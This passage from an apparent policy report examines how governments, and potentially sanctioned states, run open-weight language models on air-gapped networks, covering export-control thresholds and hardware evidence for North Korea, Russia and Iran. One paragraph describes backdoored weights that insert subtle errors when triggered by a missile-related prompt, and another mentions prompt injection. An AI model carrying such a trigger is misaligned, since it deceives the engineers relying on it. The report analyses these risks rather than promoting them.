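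Waiting for a capability to need less hardware is least useful for work against an opponent who is also improving. A missile design that met its requirements last year still meets them, but a cyberattack has to get past current defences. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3, which needs about 410 GB of memory at 4 bits, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Such attacks are most useful in the days before the update arrives, and defenders can use the same models to shorten that time. A cyber unit that waited a year for this ability to fit on a graphics card might miss the opportunity, so it has a much stronger reason than a missile laboratory to keep buying memory for the largest models.

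## Air-gapped deployments by governments

A missile laboratory or cyber unit that wants to keep its questions secret will probably run its model on an isolated network. Governments have done this since at least 2024. Officials and companies usually announce which model they installed and why, but rarely how many chips it uses or how many people use it. Most public examples are American and involve closed models, which an operator can install only with the developer's cooperation.

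### Air gaps, classified clouds and private clouds

Vendors use "air-gapped" loosely. Under NIST's definition, data can enter or leave an air-gapped system only if a person transfers it. For example, a server in a locked room with no cable leaving the building qualifies.

A classified cloud is a set of data centres that serves many government sites over a secure network, with no connection to the public internet. Oracle, for example, runs ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers, which together handle work up to top secret, according to *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026). Governments often connect classified networks to less secret ones through automated filters, so some of these clouds would not meet NIST's definition of an air gap. Nguyen (2026) says in *Air-Gapped* that such clouds are making isolation a security objective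 instead of a fixed condition.

In a private cloud, the customer rents machines in a company's data centres, and software settings block access from the public internet and other customers. The company still manages the machines over its own network, so a wrong setting could expose the data.

VIDIZMO, which sells software for isolated networks, suggests checking that every model runs locally, not just the language model. For example, a system that answers questions about recorded meetings also needs a model to transcribe speech. If the transcription model runs on an outside service, the recordings leave the network.

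### Commercial models on American classified networks

In May 2024, Microsoft announced an isolated version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies to use on highly classified material. About 10,000 people could in theory have access, according to Fortune (2024). *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies* (McKay) reports that the work took 18 months and included overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa.

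The model could read the files that users gave it but did not learn from them. Microsoft presented this as a safeguard, because secrets that are not stored in the weights cannot leak to other users through them. Open-weight models work the same way unless the operator trains them further.

Anthropic's Claude also reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal in which the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS) provided the secure software and cloud that hosted it, according to Fortune (2026).

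In May 2026, the US War Department, formerly the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks. Level 6 handles information up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and level 7 is for more sensitive work. The department said the AI was meant to combine data, improve awareness of complex situations and support decisions. It reported 1.3 million users in five months on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, but gave no figure for the classified networks.

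The Pentagon was exposed to a dispute with its AI supplier even though its systems were isolated. Anthropic wanted contract terms to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and began replacing Claude, and the two sides went to court. The dispute became public in February, and by 10 September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called relying on a single model a mistake. An operator with open weights is safer in this respect, because no developer can withdraw a copy already on the operator's disks.

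### The nuclear weapons laboratories

In the most relevant American example, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network. Researchers there share the machine with those at the two other US nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The stated purposes include studying how plutonium ages, guarding against biological threats, analysing diagnostic data and improving experimental design.

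Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), quoted by van der Weij on the forum LessWrong, reports that an OpenAI representative brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. OpenAI had to guard against theft because o3 is closed. Someone carrying the open-weight K3 into a laboratory would only have to make sure that nobody had tampered with the files.

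Venado has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each combining a CPU with an accelerator of the same generation as the H100. It could hold 80 copies of K3 at 32 chips per copy, the number used in Hyperstack's test. However, much of the machine's work is weapons simulation, and the laboratory did not announce how many chips o3 uses or how many users it has. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports a plan to give about 15,000 scientists access to OpenAI's models, but that figure covers the national laboratories generally.

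One staff member told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that people quickly came to depend on the model. Another hoped it could help find a high explosive that is safer to handle, or make weapon components cheaper to manufacture. These accounts are good evidence that weapons scientists want such a tool, but they are not evidence that it has changed a weapon.

Moving Venado to the secure network cut off several unclassified research projects that had been using it. According to Vox, this is a major reason for two new supercomputers planned for summer 2026, one for weapons research and one for less secret science. Even a well-funded laboratory can need a second machine if some of its projects can't use the network the first one is on.

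### Open models on American isolated networks

On 29 June 2026, Palantir announced that it would bring NVIDIA's open Nemotron models to US agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir unveils engine for deploying NVIDIA Nemotron*. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* says the models will run on NVIDIA hardware in air-gapped environments. Its examples of government work are mostly civilian, such as food and highway safety. The announcement does not name the agencies or give the number of users or chips, and it comes from a company with products to sell, so it is better evidence of a plan than of a working system.

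Agencies will be able to train the Nemotron models on their own data and keep the resulting weights, which is harder with a closed model. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to do this training in accredited data centres, where company staff would rarely have access to the data and would need security clearances when they did. A model trained on secrets may reveal them in its answers, so the operator has to keep it off networks with a lower classification.

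American agencies will probably avoid Chinese weights, which limits their choice of open models. One American option is Beam 1.0, whose developer, Reflection, is one of the eight companies with Pentagon agreements. In Artificial Analysis' November ranking, Beam 1.0 and another American model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, each scored less than half as much as the Chinese model K3.1 Pro. A sanctioned state willing to use Chinese models could therefore have a better open model than an American agency that avoids them, although the agency can also use closed models.

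Small deployments need much less support. Arun Maiya of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research organisation, wrote OnPrem.LLM, a Python package that IDA says can run open models on non-public documents, including on air-gapped networks.

### The United Kingdom

*Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025) reports a successful 15-user trial of a much smaller system at the UK's Department for Business and Trade. Staff wanted to sort the articles of trade agreements by topic, extract data from long documents, and analyse consultation responses and parliamentary debates. Some teams had previously run open models on CPUs only. Lambert gives Llama and Mistral as examples of models that need GPUs but does not say which models the department installed.

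The system runs on GPUs rented from AWS, in a private cloud that the department keeps separate from the public internet. This is not an air gap, though it may be enough for trade policy. Lambert calls cost one of the biggest challenges, even at this size. The department shares the GPUs among teams and is testing larger models on smaller machines.

### China

The evidence from China comes mostly from tenders, in which a military unit describes what it wants to buy. A tender shows demand but not whether anyone delivered the system or whether it works.

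The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of documents from six months of 2025 in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. These were a tiny share of the notices on the procurement site, which posts about 25,000 a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company whose computers mainly use Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. According to Taipei Times (2025), Reuters found demand for Huawei chips and use of them by PLA affiliates but could not verify all the tenders in Jamestown's study.

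Other units asked for American chips. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA research laboratory's request in May 2025 for sixteen export-controlled H100s. The laboratory wanted to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics using DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. At 16 bits per parameter, the two models need about 205 GB of memory, which three H100s can provide. Sixteen have 1,280 GB, just above the roughly 1,120 GB needed to train all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model. The laboratory may therefore have planned to adapt the larger model to its own data, not just run it.

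McFaul and Bresnick also found a July 2025 request for a server with NVIDIA H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", which could include modelling weapons. In August 2025, a unit requested a DeepSeek system for translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison. Most of the chip requests they reviewed were for machines on the buyer's own premises, which makes an isolated network possible but does not prove there was one.

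Press reports describe a few systems already in use. The general hospital of the PLA's Central Theatre Command uses a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to recommend treatments and keeps patient data on local servers, according to Notebookcheck. DeepSeek built that version on Meta's Llama, so the hospital is probably using weights derived from an American model. In May 2025, a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said their team was using DeepSeek but did not describe the hardware.

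Chinese military papers make larger claims, some of them doubtful. Jamestown cites one paper that puts DeepSeek at about an eighth the size of GPT-4, although OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Experts at an artillery academy recommend V3 for small drones because it is more compact than R1, but the two models have the same design. These papers are weak evidence of what the PLA runs.

| Operator | Model | Hardware | Users | Date | Isolation |
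|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | GPT-4 | supercomputer in Iowa | about 10,000 with potential access | May 2024 | classified cloud |
| US nuclear weapons laboratories | o3 | Venado (2,560 Grace Hopper chips, shared) | – | August 2025 | classified network |
| US military | models from eight companies' agreements | – | – | May 2026 (agreements) | classified networks |
| US agencies, through Palantir | Nemotron | NVIDIA | – | June 2026 (announced) | described as air-gapped |
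| UK Department for Business and Trade | open models | rented GPUs at AWS | 15 | July 2025 | private cloud |
| PLA research laboratory | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | 16 H100s (requested) | – | May 2025 | – |
| PLA theatre command hospital | DeepSeek-R1 70B | local servers | – | – | local; air gap unconfirmed |

### Bringing a model across the gap

An operator first uses an internet-connected machine to download the weights, the program that serves them and all the libraries and drivers that program needs. Katonic, which sells AI software, warns that most AI systems need a connection for updates, licence checks and usage reports, and fail without one. Operators can therefore benefit from disconnecting that machine from the network and starting the model there before transferring the files, when they can still reconnect and download any missing library.

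Staff then calculate a hash for each file, a short code that changes if any bit of the file changes, and compare it with the value the developer published. They also scan the software for malware. Some older weight formats can run hidden code when a program opens them, so a careful site accepts only formats that store nothing but data. Copying K3 to a portable drive at 1 gigabyte a second takes about 26 minutes, and the inspection probably takes much longer.

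On the isolated side, staff recalculate the hashes and copy the files to the server. The drive normally stays inside so nobody can use it to carry secrets out.

The site then has to test the model, because a model can load normally and still give wrong answers, as V4-Pro did with NVIDIA's faulty serving program. The benchmark questions and the dashboards that track the results have to come in with the software, according to tianpan.co (2026). People also need a tool inside the network for marking answers right or wrong, and setting it up is often the slowest part of building the tests. A laboratory could save some time by running the same unclassified questions on the connected machine and comparing the answers.

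An isolated model cannot search the web, so the operator supplies a library of documents. Software splits them into passages, and a small model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the prompt. *Design and Evaluation of a Secure Air-Gapped LLM-Based Intelligence Analysis Framework* describes such a system for intelligence analysts, which uses a model with about 400 billion parameters.

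Retrieval also saves processing time, which matters most on weak hardware. Ten passages of 500 tokens make a 5,000-token prompt. Ziskind's four Macs would process it in about 21 seconds, a small fraction of the time the whole equipment manual would take. But the search can miss a relevant passage, and the model will then answer without it.

To update the model, the site repeats the same steps. It should keep the old version until the new one has passed its tests. Storing both K3 and K3.1 Pro takes about 3.1 terabytes of disk space.

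### What isolation costs besides hardware

Models on isolated networks go out of date. GPT-4 was already more than a year old when Microsoft announced its isolated version. OpenAI delivered o3 to Los Alamos within weeks of its release, so the delay can be short when the developer helps. Adding new documents can give an old model recent facts but won't improve its reasoning. A plutonium laboratory can probably manage with a year-old model, while a cyber unit also needs regular updates on newly published software flaws.

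Engineers also lose tools that need the internet. A coding agent that tries to install a library from an online repository will fail unless the site has its own copy. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's restrictions, which blocked other software from calling the models and kept the official from connecting a model to an inbox or building agents. This is one person's estimate, and because the platform is unclassified, the difference came from security rules rather than an air gap. An isolated network may well have stricter rules.

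When something breaks, the site's own staff have to fix it. The user who tested K3 on sixteen H200s could switch from vLLM to SGLang within the same project because both could be downloaded. Engineers at an isolated site cannot post an error log on a public forum, and if they ask for help, they must describe the fault without revealing what they were doing. American agencies can bring in company staff with security clearances. A sanctioned state would need programmers who can read and repair the serving software's code.

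Weights from a foreign developer may also carry hidden behaviour. A developer could train a model to write sound code in most cases but introduce a subtle error whenever the prompt concerns a particular missile. Testers would miss this unless they used the trigger, and a matching hash would confirm only that the site had the file the developer published. The model could still give a bad answer behind an air gap, even though it couldn't send secrets out. Engineers can reduce the risk by checking calculations independently or comparing the outputs of models from different developers.

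Some Chinese military analysts worry that adversaries could manipulate open models, according to Jamestown. Recorded Future (2025) judges that the PLA and China's defence industry have nevertheless very likely adapted foreign models for intelligence work.

### The case for air-gapped systems

*Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues that defence organisations, research laboratories and critical infrastructure operators should run AI on isolated networks. Viggh and Tsagaratos wrote the report at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, with sponsorship from the Air Force's AI Accelerator.

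Advocates of air-gapped systems object to cloud models mainly because the provider can see every query. They cite the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT. They also warn of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, and of hidden biases that could influence reports or leaders' decisions. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR add legal risks when an organisation hands its data to a foreign company. They argue that an air-gapped system gives the organisation control of both its data and its AI.

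The argument is strongest on the privacy of queries. But the Samsung example supports self-hosting more than a full air gap, since a private cloud like the British one would also have kept the code away from ChatGPT. Isolation protects less against the other technical risks. Biases are already in the weights, and a document brought inside can contain hidden instructions, although the model then has no way to send data out.

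A sanctioned state has a much stronger reason to isolate its models than the American organisations the paper discusses. An American cloud company could tell the US government what the state's weapons engineers were asking, and even a Chinese service would expose the weapons programme to a foreign company.

### What the cases imply for a sanctioned state

These examples show that isolation itself is routine, though none comes from North Korea, Iran or Russia. It requires portable drives, freely available software and a few competent engineers. A weapons laboratory that keeps its computers off the internet already has most of the procedures.

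Hardware and support are harder to copy. The American and British operators could legally buy or rent chips, and companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and AWS installed the models or provided the systems that ran them. Chinese military units are closer to a sanctioned state's position because they use open weights and sometimes ask for chips they cannot legally import. But they also have contractors and an accelerator manufacturer, Huawei, in their own country.

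A sanctioned state may not need a machine as large as Venado to run a similar model. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, the single-card model that came close to o3 on Epoch's scale, was released nine months after OpenAI's delivery to Los Alamos. The small model probably knows fewer obscure facts, and one card could not serve three laboratories. But one air-gapped gaming PC could give a few engineers a model of roughly o3's general ability.

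## What export controls restrict and what hardware sanctioned states have

Under UN sanctions, no country may sell North Korea a gaming PC or a server that can hold K3. The United States wrote its separate AI chip rules mainly to slow China's AI industry, and they don't cover most of the desktop machines and ordinary servers that can run large models. For North Korea, Iran and Russia, the general embargoes matter more because they cover nearly everything. All three states have some hardware anyway, although the evidence on how much is uneven.

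### The US chip thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A multiplication and an addition count as two operations, and if a chip works at several precisions, its TPP is the highest result. An H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800.

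BIS introduced the present categories in October 2023, replacing a more complicated test (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A chip falls in the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (roughly TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). Without the density test, a manufacturer could sell many small chips that together match a large one. A second category covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips.

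Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt below 4,800. Above that, a gaming card needs a licence for some destinations, but its exporter may qualify for an exception. To use the exception for China or another country under a US arms embargo, the exporter must notify the government, which decides within 25 days whether to require a licence, according to National Law Review (2023).

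The table applies the formula to hardware in this report, using manufacturers' specifications where they exist and rough estimates for the Mac and the server CPU.

| Hardware | TPP (calculated) | Memory bandwidth | Position under the chip rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB300 | 60,000 | 8 TB/s | strictest category |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 TB/s | strictest category |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 6,700 | 1.8 TB/s | covered, with an exception for non-data-centre chips |
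| NVIDIA H20 | 2,370 | 4.0 TB/s | just below the thresholds; separate licence requirement since April 2025 |
| RTX 3090 gaming card | 2,300 | 0.9 TB/s | not covered |
| DGX Spark desktop | 2,000 | 0.3 TB/s | not covered |
| Mac Studio M3 Ultra | 800 | 0.8 TB/s | not covered |
| AMD EPYC 9355 server CPU | 230 | 0.6 TB/s | not covered |

Total processing performance (TPP) measures arithmetic throughput but not memory bandwidth, which usually limits how fast a model generates text. NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market with about a seventh of the H200's arithmetic throughput, but it reads memory faster than an H100. This makes it good at generating text, though poor for training. The US government later closed this gap for the H20 by requiring NVIDIA to get a licence to export it.

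In December 2024, BIS added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory, but these do not cover ordinary DDR5 modules. In Wang and colleagues' hybrid server, the chip controls cover the two RTX 5090s but not the two CPUs or the 1.15 terabytes of DDR5. Four Mac Studios, which can hold the full K3, are entirely outside the chip controls.

### The general embargoes

Shipping a Mac Studio to North Korea still requires a US licence, as does shipping almost anything except food and medicine. The embargo on Iran covers nearly all goods and services, with exceptions that include devices for personal communication. For Russia, the United States has required licences since 2022 for everything on its list of controlled goods, and has since extended the requirement to many ordinary electronics, listed by customs code.

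The embargoes differ in who has to obey them. The UN Security Council banned all sales of machinery and electrical equipment to North Korea in December 2017, and the ban binds both China and the United States. The UN measures against Iran, which came back into force in September 2025, mainly target its nuclear and missile programmes. Russia faces no UN sanctions, since it can veto them. The embargo on Russia comes from the United States, the European Union, Japan and other allies, and a company in China or India breaks no local law by selling Russia an ordinary server. If the server contains American chips, the seller may still be violating US law, because the United States claims authority over those chips wherever they are.

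Monitoring has also weakened. Until April 2024, a UN panel of experts reported on violations of the North Korean sanctions. After Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace it. The team's May 2025 report dealt mainly with arms. According to Kim Sang-bae's *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, the report concluded that Russia had supplied North Korea with air defence systems and electronic warfare equipment since November 2024. A few graphics cards would be much harder to detect than an air defence system.

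### Published weights

The US government has tried to control model weights once. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 added entry 4E091 to the control list for certain advanced closed-weight models, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The restrictions also applied to some models trained abroad on controlled American chips. The rule did not cover published weights.

The rule never took effect in practice. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it, including its controls on closed weights, in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

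A narrower provision still applies to advanced chips. In May 2025, BIS also warned that supplying them can require a licence, whatever the destination, if the supplier knows that someone will use them to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* says this applies older "catch-all" controls, which depend on what the exporter knows about the end use. The provision restricts hardware suppliers, so it can't be used to withdraw a published model.

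An American engineer who helped an Iranian laboratory install K3 would probably be breaking the law, because the embargo covers services as well as goods. However, no US export control stops a developer from publishing model weights that an Iranian laboratory can then download.

### The American rules of 2026

In January 2026, the United States loosened its chip controls for China but not for other sanctioned buyers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider applications to export the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, where they previously presumed a refusal. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second, and the GB300 exceeds both limits. This rule therefore does restrict memory bandwidth, which limits decode.

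Under the conditions, total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what its maker has sold to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test at least a sample of every shipment. The applicant must also list any remote users in Russia, Iran, North Korea and several other countries. BIS still presumes that it will refuse applications for direct sales to Russia, Iran or North Korea.

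The November rule deals with chips that stay abroad while Chinese companies use them over the internet. Since 2023, US rules had barred the sale of advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going, but many lawyers thought renting time on someone else's chips was still allowed. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and much of that capacity served Chinese customers.

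A US rule covers companies based in Macau or in countries under US arms embargoes. These countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give these companies access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres already providing this much access had 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, bringing the number of countries with this requirement to about 45.

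The threshold of twelve million TPP is roughly 750 H100s or H200s. That many H200s could run about 47 copies of K3 at sixteen chips each, so the threshold is aimed at companies that train models or serve a large public. Smaller rentals can still be illegal, because the embargoes on North Korea and Iran already bar American companies from renting even one chip to either country.

The new rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, and had supported a bill to give it authority to regulate the practice. BIS now says its 2023 rule already prohibited the practice.

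The outcome matters less for a weapons laboratory than for a Chinese AI company. Data Center Dynamics' *Think tank warns North Korea could use public cloud providers* covers an analyst's warning that North Korea might train military AI on rented machines. This is at least plausible, since a state could train on public data, but a laboratory would need its own hardware to handle engineers' secret questions.

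### China's draft controls

China supplies most of the largest open-weight models, and in October 2026 it proposed controls of its own. The draft adds 40 technologies to its catalogue of restricted exports, 23 of them related to AI. For large models, it covers the weights and core private know-how, such as training checkpoints and source code. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model needs to meet only one of three tests:

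- training that took at least 10^26 operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance, usage or training efficiency

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October. The largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The second test covers K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The third is broad enough that it could cover a much smaller model, such as one that ranks well for efficiency, and the draft names no ranking body. Accounts differ on how the tests combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size test as applying to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal term for data whose leak could harm national security or the economy.

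China's commerce ministry says its proposed AI export controls don't cover models and other technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ministry promises that developers of new open-source work will get automatic licences by registering.

The draft therefore looks more like a way to monitor open releases than a plan to end them, though a government that registers every release can also refuse one. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that which transfers need approval will depend on the final text. The consultation closed on 15 November.

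A temporary registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement. Developers must register if they license a listed technology abroad or transfer its ownership. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. The requirement did not stop Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, less than three weeks later. MiniMax's M4 is also over the 2 trillion mark and would be another test of whether the requirement stops releases.

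The ministry gave misuse by "non-state actors or malicious entities" as one reason for the controls, citing attacks on infrastructure and defence systems as the example. The controls did not target North Korea or Iran in particular.

### North Korea

The best public evidence of North Korea's hardware comes from AI papers its scientists published in international journals. South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy, a state research body, read papers published between 2023 and 2026 by researchers at Kim Il Sung University, the State Academy of Sciences and other North Korean institutions. *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡* (羅, 2026) reports that the papers name three chips, all launched between 2016 and 2018.

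| Chip | Type | Memory | TPP (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Tesla P100 | data-centre accelerator | up to 16 GB | 340 |
| NVIDIA GeForce RTX 2070 | gaming card | 8 GB | 960 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 820 | phone processor | – | – |

Both NVIDIA chips fall far below the US thresholds for advanced computing, so only the embargo makes it illegal to send them to North Korea. They reached the country anyway, and the institute suspects they came through second-hand markets or third countries.

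The researchers used the chips for face recognition, speech synthesis, intonation recognition and tracking objects in video, all of which need far less memory than a large language model. The institute concludes that North Korea has at least laboratory-scale servers and consumer cards, enough to repeat such experiments, but not necessarily any large AI infrastructure. It also found a strong interest in lightweight algorithms, which is consistent with limited hardware.

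A paper that names an RTX 2070 shows that someone had one, but not how many there were or whether the same laboratory had something better. The sample is also biased towards weak hardware, because civilian academics choose what to publish abroad and have good reason not to mention a recent accelerator that their country is forbidden to own. Missile engineers don't publish in these journals at all. The three chips are therefore a minimum, and North Korea may have much more or better hardware.

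Repetition in the press can make this evidence look stronger than it is. U.Today's *Banned GPUs Help North Korea Expand Crypto Heists* (2025) names an "RTX 2700", which NVIDIA has never sold and which is almost certainly an error for the RTX 2070. Kim Sang-bae's column is probably based on the institute's study, because it lists the same three types of hardware (older server chips, consumer cards and mobile processors). The column goes further than the academic papers by linking this hardware to military tasks such as analysing reconnaissance images and controlling drones.

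38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) gives some independent support for the military link, since it found published North Korean work on wargaming and surveillance. Its companion study, *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), traced the country's collaborations with foreign scientists by searching papers for technical keywords. Both rely on publications, so, like the institute's analysis, they miss unpublished work.

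Two reports from 2026 show that North Koreans have since started using language models. The South Korean security firm Genians examined infrastructure used by Kimsuky, a hacking group that the US Treasury says is part of North Korean intelligence. The firm found Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs for running models locally, along with software for searching stolen documents, transcribing speech and building agents, according to 24 Kanal's *Хакери Північної Кореї автоматизували свої атаки за допомогою ШІ*, which relays Reuters.

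This is the clearest case of a sanctioned state's operators running models themselves, and a weapons laboratory could learn from their branch of government. It is weak evidence about hardware because all three programs run on an ordinary laptop and a hacking group's servers may be outside North Korea.

The other report concerns Fountain of Wisdom, a chatbot that Kim Il Sung University showed at an exhibition in Pyongyang in October. It answers questions about science and technology. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* (2026) says it is unclear whether the university trained its own model or adapted an open one. GSMinfo's *Північна Корея показала власного ШІ-чат-бота, з яким не можна говорити про політику* describes an open model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen as likely. That seems right given the chips in the university's papers, because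 adapting a small open model takes a few cards, while training a competent one from scratch takes thousands.

North Korea is probably shorter of chips than of skilled staff. *北, 올해 '최우수 정보기술' 10개 선정...인공지능(AI) 두각* (이, 2026) reports that state media's list of the ten best IT organisations of 2026 includes the university's AI institute, for its work on generative AI, and another of the university's institutes, for building a cloud computing system. These are the government's own claims, and the thefts attributed to North Korean hackers are better evidence of talent. Kim Kwang Hyok, who heads the AI institute, has said that North Korea sends students and researchers to Russia and elsewhere, but that sanctions remain a major barrier to exchanges, according to The Moscow Times' *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia* (2025).

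North Korea should also be able to afford a few servers. Four Mac Studios cost $89,000, and The Record reported that the FBI blames North Korea for stealing about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026.

Electricity is short across North Korea, and Kim Sang-bae counts this among the reasons the country cannot develop cutting-edge models. The shortage matters less for running a model. Sixteen B200s need about 35 kilowatts with cooling, and four Mac Studios use less power than many electric kettles. A nuclear or missile site that already has a protected power supply could run either. A data centre with thousands of accelerators would be much harder to power.

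### Russia

Russia has far more hardware than North Korea, and some of the quantities are public because Russian companies bought the hardware openly before the invasion of Ukraine. In 2021 the internet company Yandex put three supercomputers on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest. Yandex says they contain 1,592, 1,088 and 1,096 NVIDIA A100s, 3,776 in total. The state-controlled bank Sber listed another, Christofari Neo, whose published core count works out to 792 A100s.

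These are the most reliable numbers for any of the three states, because the owners reported them when they had no reason to hide anything and each machine had to pass a speed test to get on the list. The A100 is two generations old, and its TPP of about 5,000 is just above the strictest US threshold. The largest Yandex machine could hold about fifty copies of K3 in memory, at 32 chips each, if the serving software supports such old chips. But the machines belong to companies that use them for search, banking and their own models, and it is not known how many the defence industry could borrow.

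The most important evidence of later imports comes from customs records. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers built for AI to Russia between April and August of that year, for about $300 million. Each server can hold eight accelerators. If every server was full, the shipments contained almost 8,900 accelerators, more than twice as many as Yandex's three machines contain.

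That total is an upper estimate, because customs forms list the server and its price but not always the chips inside. The price supports the estimate, however, because the servers cost about $270,000 each, roughly what one with eight H100s sold for at the time. An empty server would have cost a small fraction of that.

Wider trade data suggest that this was not an isolated leak. The Kyiv School of Economics found that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of "battlefield goods" in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10% less than before the sanctions. The category includes chips and computers that Western governments have found in Russian weapons or consider critical to making them. The school is Ukrainian and campaigns for stricter enforcement, but it works from Russian customs records that other researchers also use. The figures cover electronics in general, so they show that components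 reach Russia in bulk but not how many are accelerators.

Russia can't replace these imports with its own chips. Taiwan's TSMC stopped making the most advanced Russian-designed processors in 2022, and Russian factories are more than a decade behind. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left the country that year. Yandex and Sber still have enough specialists to train large models, which is much harder than installing existing ones.

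### Iran

Fewer figures are available for Iran, and most come from officials who want to show that sanctions have failed. In May 2021, the government unveiled a supercomputer called Simorgh at Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran. It gave the machine's speed as 0.56 petaflops and planned to raise it to one petaflop. Supercomputer speeds normally refer to 64-bit arithmetic, which language models don't use. On that measure, about ten H100s would match Simorgh. But a machine built from hundreds of ordinary server processors could be slow by this standard and still have many terabytes of memory, which is what a model such as K3 needs first.

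Court records are stronger evidence, but they are older. In 2017 the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE pleaded guilty in the United States to sending Iran about $32 million of American goods over six years, including servers and network equipment. The plea shows that ordinary servers, which hybrid inference depends on, reached Iran in large numbers during an earlier embargo. None of the equipment was AI hardware, because ZTE was building phone networks.

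Iranian officials also presented a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025. They said it used open-source models and would keep working if the country lost its internet connection. Both claims are plausible, because any downloaded model can run without an internet connection. They imply that Iranian data centres have some accelerators, but the number cannot be inferred from them.

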